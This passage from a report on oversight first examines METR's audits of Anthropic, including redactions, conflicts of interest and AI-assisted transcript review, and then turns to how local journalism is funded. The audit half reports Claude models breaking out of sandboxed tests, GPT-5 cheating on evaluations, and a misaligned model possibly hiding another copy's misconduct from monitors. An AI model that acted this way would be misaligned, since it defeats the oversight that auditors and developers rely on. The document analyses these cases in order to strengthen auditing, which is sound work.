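The most detailed public evidence on what such an auditor can do comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

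Outside auditors can find faults in a developer's evidence. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its models and cited the results as evidence that the models could not yet automate research. In a May 2026 review, METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

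In October, METR reviewed a more worrying subject, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

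These judgments are compatible. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great damage, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The November assessment went much deeper. METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup at the point where AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress.

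In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but most readers would have imagined a number further below two, and only someone with both versions could have noticed how close the estimate was.

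METR's own estimate was that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include values above and below the company's threshold of two, so METR could not determine whether the company had crossed it, even after eleven weeks inside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low.

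Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, was less cautious. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the published evidence that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on the progress it expected. The timing suggests that METR's work may have mattered, but doesn't prove it.

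Readers of the November assessment have to take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. Anthropic's reason is believable, since rivals would want to know how it speeds up its research, but outsiders can't check whether that reason applies to every redaction. In a pilot METR ran earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Secrecy may become more of a problem as evaluators get closer to what developers most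 want to protect.

| Question | METR, with access | A reader of METR's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic's public wording match its private estimate? | Could compare them directly | Learns of the gap because METR described it |
| How much faster is progress? | About twice as fast, with a wide margin | Sees the estimate but little of the best evidence |
| Could the July models have caused a catastrophe? | Probably not, judging by their abilities | Can partly check this against public tests |
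| Were the models misaligned? | Could not rule it out | Could not rule it out |
| Did Anthropic leave anything important out of what it shared? | Could notice only if other evidence pointed to it | Cannot tell |

### What company auditors have that AI auditors lack

Investors never see most of a financial auditor's evidence. They rely on a short opinion because laws, standards and inspectors give the auditor reasons to be careful. As of December 2026, few of those arrangements exist for auditors of AI developers.

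| | Company audit | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Listed companies must have an audit | None in the US, and a qualified commitment under the EU code |
| Agreed standards | Detailed rules for accounts and for audits | No settled standard for catastrophic risk |
| Liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine | No special liability |
| Payment | The client pays, but independent directors do the hiring | The developer chooses, and some evaluators refuse its money |
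| Rotation | Lead partners must change, and in Europe so must firms | None |
| Inspection of the auditors | Public regulators read a selection of audit files | None |

The lack of standards may be the hardest problem to solve. An accountant can test a sale against a written rule on when to record revenue, but no comparable rule exists for deciding that a model is safe enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that a company may simply have trained its models to do well on the tests.

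Liability would also be hard to copy, because small evaluators have too little money to cover large losses. An accounting firm with billions in revenue has a lot to lose in a lawsuit. But if a non-profit with $20 million wrongly approved a model that then did $10 billion of damage, the victims could recover at most 0.2 percent of their losses from the non-profit. Serious liability would probably drive small evaluators out and leave the work to large consulting firms, which have more business with developers to protect.

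Anthropic has named Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as evaluators alongside METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. It is far too large to depend on that income, but an auditor can fear losing a client even when it doesn't need the money, as Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron illustrates.

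METR takes no cash from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that many others remain. METR accepts free use of developers' models. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose own funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

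Those ties would disqualify many financial auditors. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and wording, so its findings don't look biased in Anthropic's favour. The ties could still influence decisions that outsiders never see, such as which questions to drop when time runs short.

Gyges makes the stronger point that Anthropic has power over METR because it can end METR's access whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. If METR expects to lose access next year over a harsh report this year, it has a reason to soften the report. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, because every AI reporter would write about it, but that protects METR only as long as the press has enough reporters to cover the story.

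### Too few people

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and not all of them test models. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and cannot veto their risk analyses. Teams of that size at all six companies in the Accord would need 36 people, more than METR's entire staff, leaving nobody to rotate in or check anyone else's work.

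The November assessment took roughly 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour working week. A $10 million financial audit would take 40,000 hours at an assumed $250 an hour. METR needed fewer hours because it was studying one question rather than the whole company, but the auditors in the Accord are supposed to cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the models' behaviour.

Governments employ evaluators too. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't need donations, though it also relies on developers for access. All of these bodies struggle to match what developers pay. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic offered researchers salaries of over $300,000 plus shares. Anthropic's former employees know its systems best, but under the company's own criterion they would have to give up their shares before they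 could evaluate it.

An evaluator also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An organisation of 35 people will struggle to match the security of the companies it inspects, and developers that want to limit evaluators' access can point to such risks.

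### Using AI to check AI

The best argument for AI-assisted auditing is the amount of material to review. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did during a run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then read. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

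Reading a random sample wouldn't replace this search, because sampling is as bad at catching rare incidents as it is at catching rare frauds. If auditors read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million transcripts and found nothing wrong, the rest could still contain more than 400,000 incidents. AI developers are an extreme case of the *heavier load*, because their own agents write most of the records that need checking.

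AI can also catch AI misbehaving. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). To gain confidence that the results weren't misleading, METR still had to ask OpenAI to complete a checklist.

The objection is that the inspector comes to rely on the company it inspects. Anthropic gave METR the records for its November assessment, along with free AI access, which METR used mostly to analyse data. If training has led Claude to treat a certain shortcut as harmless, a second copy of Claude may do the same. A seriously misaligned model might even hide another copy's misconduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but its approval can't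 count as an outside opinion.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic found those transcripts itself, but only while gathering files that METR, an outsider, had to see.

The larger search found all four break-ins again and nothing else as serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches half of such incidents has a one in 16 chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

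Auditors could reduce their dependence on the AI reviewer by planting fake violations among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They could also add a second model from another developer, which would be less likely to miss the same violations as Claude. Anthropic is unlikely to let an auditor send its secrets to OpenAI's servers, so the second model would probably have to be one that auditors can run on their own machines. Such models tend to be less capable, but the developer can't withdraw them.

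### Proposals for standards and funding

Desai wants the Accord's signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Accountants have begun to adapt their existing services. Their American professional body, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer a standard examination of a firm's security controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This should help a business choose an AI agent for customer service, but it isn't designed to find out whether a developer's next model could cause a catastrophe.

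Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing AI developers, not to do audits itself. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's outside testing, with limited time and access. The highest would be strong enough for governments that distrust each other to rely on in a treaty. Stating the level of each audit would prevent a company from presenting a brief test as a thorough audit.

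AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a target of $13 million to cover two years. It doesn't depend on fees from the companies it writes standards for, but its donors include Coefficient Giving and employees of AI developers, so Gyges's complaint about METR's funding partly applies to AVERI too.

Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits even if no law does. Insurers are the most promising, because an insurer that has to pay for losses wants an honest auditor. This can work for ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a client's files. But an insurer has little reason to spend money on accurately measuring the risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because it couldn't pay for the damage anyway.

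Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because there is no mature science to audit against. A certificate based on weak tests could make people feel safer than they should. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, publishing as much evidence as possible so that others can judge both the company and the investigators. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. The November redactions show how difficult it is to publish this evidence in practice.

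Her criticism is convincing for broad claims such as "the risk is low" but weaker for narrower ones. An auditor doesn't need a science of misalignment to check whether a company counted its survey answers correctly, disclosed its incidents or followed its own safety policy. Standards could start with those questions, provided auditors make clear in their reports what they did not check.

None of these proposals would stop a developer from dismissing an auditor it dislikes. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Companies could still choose a lenient regulator. To prevent that, the government would need enough experts to recognise lenient regulators and revoke their licences.

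A levy would go further. If the six companies each paid $20 million a year into a public fund, and an evaluator cost $400,000 including computing, the fund could employ 300 evaluators, more than eight times METR's staff. A public body would assign them, so no company could cut off an evaluator's pay after a bad report. A law would be needed to make the companies keep paying and keep opening their files. Politicians would then control the money, and they recently cut the budget of the American audit regulator, which is also funded by a levy.

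## Other ways to pay for reporting

Technology companies, governments and donors now replace some of the income that newspapers have lost. They can fund journalism that readers and advertisers won't pay for, but they can also withdraw their money, and reporters should be scrutinizing many of them.

### Licence deals

AI companies pay some publishers for the right to train models on their articles or use them in answers. Most of the publicly reported money goes to very large publishers:

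| Publisher | Who pays | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp (*Wall Street Journal* and others) | OpenAI | Over $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Publisher of the *Times of India* | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

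The News Corp figures come from The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, and the Indian ones from Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. News Corp can expect about $100 million a year from its two deals. That is only about 1 percent of its income, since News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $2.34 billion for a single quarter:

$100 million ÷ ($2.34 billion × 4) ≈ 1.1%

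Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and ethnic media are still largely absent from this market, according to Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). Many small publishers can't afford to negotiate. An AI company also gains little from any one of them, because few people ask about any given small town.

Some local newspapers are included in AI licensing deals through the chain that owns them. Perplexity, an AI search company, licensed articles from more than 200 local newspapers owned by Gannett, now USA Today Co., according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). But Gannett decides how to spend the money, and about a year later it was laying off journalists. *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25 percent of its licence revenue, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). This rewards reporters but doesn't set anything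 aside for investigations.

Small publishers could do better by negotiating together. Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* describes the RSL Collective, which is trying to set up an organisation that would negotiate for many publishers and divide the fees, as similar bodies do in the arts. Each publisher's share would depend heavily on how the fees are divided. If two newspapers with 25 million and 300,000 visits a month shared $1 million in proportion to their visits, the smaller one would get about $12,000. Dividing the money according to how many reporters each newspaper has would be much better for watchdog work.

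### What publishers could win in court

Publishers that can't get a licensing deal can sue. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, Tobitt reports. In a separate case, nine regional publishers are seeking more than $10 billion, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2025).

The *New York Times* and other publishers claim that OpenAI infringed their rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI relies on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. In November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a case without a trial. If OpenAI wins, AI companies will have less reason to pay for training material, though they may still pay for quick access to new stories.

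The largest settlement so far did little for newspapers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and book publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That case was about pirated copies, so it's a poor guide to what a court would award for articles on an open website.

A settlement is paid only once, so even a large one would pay for fewer reporters than it seems to. If the publishers in the *Times* case received a hypothetical $10 for each work, they would get $108 million. Invested at 4 percent, that would yield $4.3 million a year, enough for about 54 reporters at $80,000 each. The owners would also be free to pay the money to shareholders instead.

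### Laws that make platforms pay

Australia passed a law in 2021 to strengthen publishers' bargaining position. The government can order a platform to negotiate with them. If the talks fail, each side names a price and an arbitrator has to choose one, which discourages extreme offers. The government never had to use this power, because Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals to avoid it. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator at the time, valued the deals at over A$200 million a year.

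The terms of the deals are confidential, so outsiders can't check how the money was split between national and local titles. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, used its share to hire more than 50 journalists in regional areas. But in 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would not renew its deals. The government then proposed charging large platforms that don't pay publishers, even if the platforms carry no news, so that they would no longer save money by dropping it.

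After Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in the country to avoid having to pay news outlets. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85 percent of their engagement on the two platforms and that about 30 percent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

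Google agreed to pay Canadian news outlets C$100 million a year. At least 63 percent goes to newspapers and news websites, and broadcasters share the rest. Each outlet's share depends on the hours its journalists work, which is fairer to small newsrooms than dividing the money by audience. An independent body distributes the money, so Google can't easily punish a newspaper for an unwelcome story.

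Canadian publishers as a group probably gained more direct income from Google than they lost from Meta. Meta had said that Facebook sent them 1.9 billion clicks in a year. At $20 of advertising per thousand page views, the rate used in the earlier example of newsroom losses, those clicks were worth $38 million, or roughly C$50 million. Google's payment is about twice that, although it partly replaced deals Google already had with some publishers. A local site that relied on Facebook for most of its readers could still have lost more than it received.

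Californian legislators dropped a similar bill in 2024 in return for a fund financed by the state and Google. The state then cut its first contribution from $30 million to $10 million. The resulting programme had $20 million for local news, according to Press Forward's *Changing How America Funds Local News* (2026).

### Tax credits for journalists

Some governments pay part of journalists' wages through tax credits. Canada has had one since 2019. In 2023 it temporarily raised the rate to 35 percent of salaries up to C$85,000, or up to C$29,750 per journalist.

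Illinois gives newsrooms a tax credit of $15,000 for each journalist they already employ and another $10,000 for each new job. If the credit is larger than the payroll taxes a newsroom owes, the state pays the difference in cash. Illinois General Assembly's *35 ILCS 18/40-10* limits the total to $5 million a year, with up to $4 million for existing jobs and up to $1 million for new ones.

In 2025 the credit supported more than 260 jobs, and two-thirds of the recipients were newsrooms with six or fewer journalists, according to Rebuild Local News' *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois*. Newsrooms claimed all the money for existing jobs but only 26 percent of the money for new ones. Publishers had good reason to be cautious about hiring. One said, "We're hanging on by a thread," and a publisher would have to keep paying a new reporter after the one-year hiring credit ended.

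The pattern was similar in 2026. By July, 55 organisations had received $4.3 million, with half of the money going outside the Chicago area and 40 percent going to non-profits, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026). USA Today Co. and Alden Global Capital, the two largest American publishers of local news, were not on the list in either year.

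Nobody has yet measured how many jobs the credit saved. Rebuild Local News helped design the law, and it did its interviews before many newsrooms had received any money. Its figure of 260 includes jobs that newsrooms would have kept anyway. If a journalist costs $60,000 a year, the credit is a cheaper way to keep one than paying the whole salary only if it saves at least one in four of the jobs it supports:

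260 × $15,000 ÷ $60,000 = 65 jobs

Researchers could compare the newsrooms that got the credit with those that applied after the money ran out. The sample would be small because the state had turned down only 15 applications by July 2026, some for reasons other than the lack of money. The late applicants may also have been less well run.

The credit pays for journalists regardless of what they cover. To qualify, a website has to publish local coverage at least once a week, which excludes investigative outlets that produce perhaps a dozen large projects a year. Recipients can also spend the cash however they like. One organisation got $150,000 and then sold eight of its Illinois newspapers to a company with a history of layoffs.

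Reporters need to watch state governments closely, so it matters that officials apply a formula instead of choosing whom to reward. Rebuild Local News found no allegations of political interference in Illinois. But legislators can still end the whole programme. New York's larger credit, worth up to $30 million a year, runs only until the end of 2027 and supports commercial outlets, according to the National Newspaper Association's *Funding available to support New York newsroom jobs* (2026). New York passed the credit in 2024 but did not open applications until February 2026.

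New Jersey gives grants instead, through a non-profit that the state created in 2018. The state still lost almost 50 local news outlets in five years, according to the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium's *2026 Impact Report* (2026). The grants may have prevented more closures, but a count from one state can't show whether they did.

### How much of the loss public money replaces

Rebuild Local News estimates that public policies will bring American community news outlets about $92 million in 2026. Newspapers' yearly income from classified advertising fell by $15 billion between 2000 and 2012, so the public money replaces very little of it:

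$92 million ÷ $15 billion ≈ 0.6%

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the classified income went to printing, delivery and profits. If newspapers spent an assumed 12 percent of it on their newsrooms, the newsrooms lost $1.8 billion a year, and the $92 million in public money replaces about 5 percent of that. The $92 million is also less than News Corp alone can expect each year from OpenAI and Meta.

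Steven Waldman, who runs Rebuild Local News, hopes to reach $1 billion a year for local news within ten years, according to Poynter (2026). That would be more than half of the newsroom loss in this example, before adjusting for inflation. It would also give politicians much more influence over whether newsrooms survive.

### When Congress took the money back

American public broadcasting is an example of that risk. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, after the White House accused the national broadcasters NPR and PBS of bias. The money went through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress had created partly to keep politicians out of decisions about programmes. The corporation, which has since closed, could protect a station from a senator who disliked a story, but Congress still controlled the total budget.

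The cut did more damage to rural stations than to the national newsrooms that politicians had complained about. Nearly half of those stations had received at least a quarter of their income from the corporation. Public radio was the only local news source in nine counties, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds*.

Donors have replaced some of the lost federal money. In Alaska, where many stations relied heavily on federal funds, donors raised $4 million for rural and tribal areas, Press Forward reports. But they can't easily replace all the federal money. Press Forward, a coalition of 144 funders, had invested $594 million in American local news by July 2026, or about $210 million a year since it began in 2023. Giving all of that to public broadcasters would have covered about 40 percent of the lost federal money. Replacing only the news would cost less,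 because much of the federal money had paid for children's programmes and transmitters.

### What donors pay for

Donors can fund an investigation that never earns money, so philanthropy suits watchdog work better than a licence or a tax credit does. The *Post and Courier* in Charleston, South Carolina, has raised more than $8 million from donors and launched a statewide investigative project, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Charleston CEO P.J. Browning is Investing and Growing the Post & Courier* (2026).

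It can be hard to tell what a donation has added. Foundation grants support eight reporting jobs at the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Midwestern Newsrooms Strengthen Fundraising Strategies* (2026). The newspaper's owner, USA Today Co., is cutting costs. The grants may have saved those jobs or paid for jobs the company would have kept anyway. Donors could reduce this risk by requiring the newspaper to maintain its own spending on reporters.

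There is little evidence on how philanthropy affects oversight. The link that Usher and Kim-Leffingwell found between non-profit news funding and corruption prosecutions may exist only because donors prefer places with an active civic life. Press Forward's 2,663 grants, averaging about $223,000 each, could support a better study. Researchers could compare public records requests, investigations and official responses at outlets that narrowly won a grant and outlets that narrowly missed one.

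Donors also have their own interests. Press Forward's local chapters gave $53 million in the year to June 2026, and they are likely to know what their communities are missing. But local donors can include the rich families, hospitals and property developers that a town's reporters should watch. A national foundation is less likely to be involved in a dispute over the county hospital, though it may lose interest in the county sooner.

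A funder can be harder to notice when its money passes through an intermediary. OpenAI has renewed a $5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The money supports work such as fundraising, data analysis and translation, so it may make investigations easier without directly paying for any. A newsroom that gets this help should disclose OpenAI's funding when it reports on one of the company's data centres.

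### Start-ups and Southern Illinois

About 300 local news outlets have opened in the United States in five years, including 75 in the past year, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. In the latest count, 170 newspapers closed, more than twice the number of outlets that opened in the past year. The new outlets also tend to be in different places from the newspapers that closed. Axios (2025) reports that nearly half of the new digital outlets are non-profits that depend on philanthropy, which is concentrated in cities.

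A rural county would struggle to pay for a newsroom by itself. If a county has 2,000 households and one in ten gives $60 a year, it raises $12,000, less than a sixth of a reporter's pay. A city with 200,000 households could raise $1.2 million at the same rate and employ about 15 reporters.

Southern Illinois Source is the new non-profit outlet in the region where Paddock Publications closed its newspapers. It opened in October 2026 as a partnership between the Illinois Press Foundation and the journalism school at Southern Illinois University. Professional reporters work with paid students, according to *Southern Illinois Source injects hope into dragging downstate news landscape* (Quick, 2026). The project therefore also creates a few of the training posts that newspapers have been losing. It plans to share its stories with outlets across the state.

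The Source's $100,000 grant would pay for one reporter at $80,000 a year for 15 months. If the outlet instead spent half of it on stories at an assumed $200 each, it could publish 250, or nearly one a week for a year for each of the five counties that lost their coverage. Someone could then be at the meeting again when a county board awards a contract. But the Raleigh probation series cost $216,500, so the whole grant would pay for less than half of one investigation on that scale.

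The Source can make up for some of this by working with others. In 2024 Molly Parker, the reporter who described the lack of coverage in Alexander County, went there with a university colleague and a student. They reported on farming and flooding for Capitol News Illinois, a non-profit news service, and ProPublica, which has far more money. A national partner can help pay for a large story once somebody has found it, but it's unlikely to pay a reporter to cover routine board meetings for years.

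The new outlet's other difficulty is that it depends on a public university, one of the region's largest institutions. If the university misspends money, the Source may have to investigate the people who help run the outlet.
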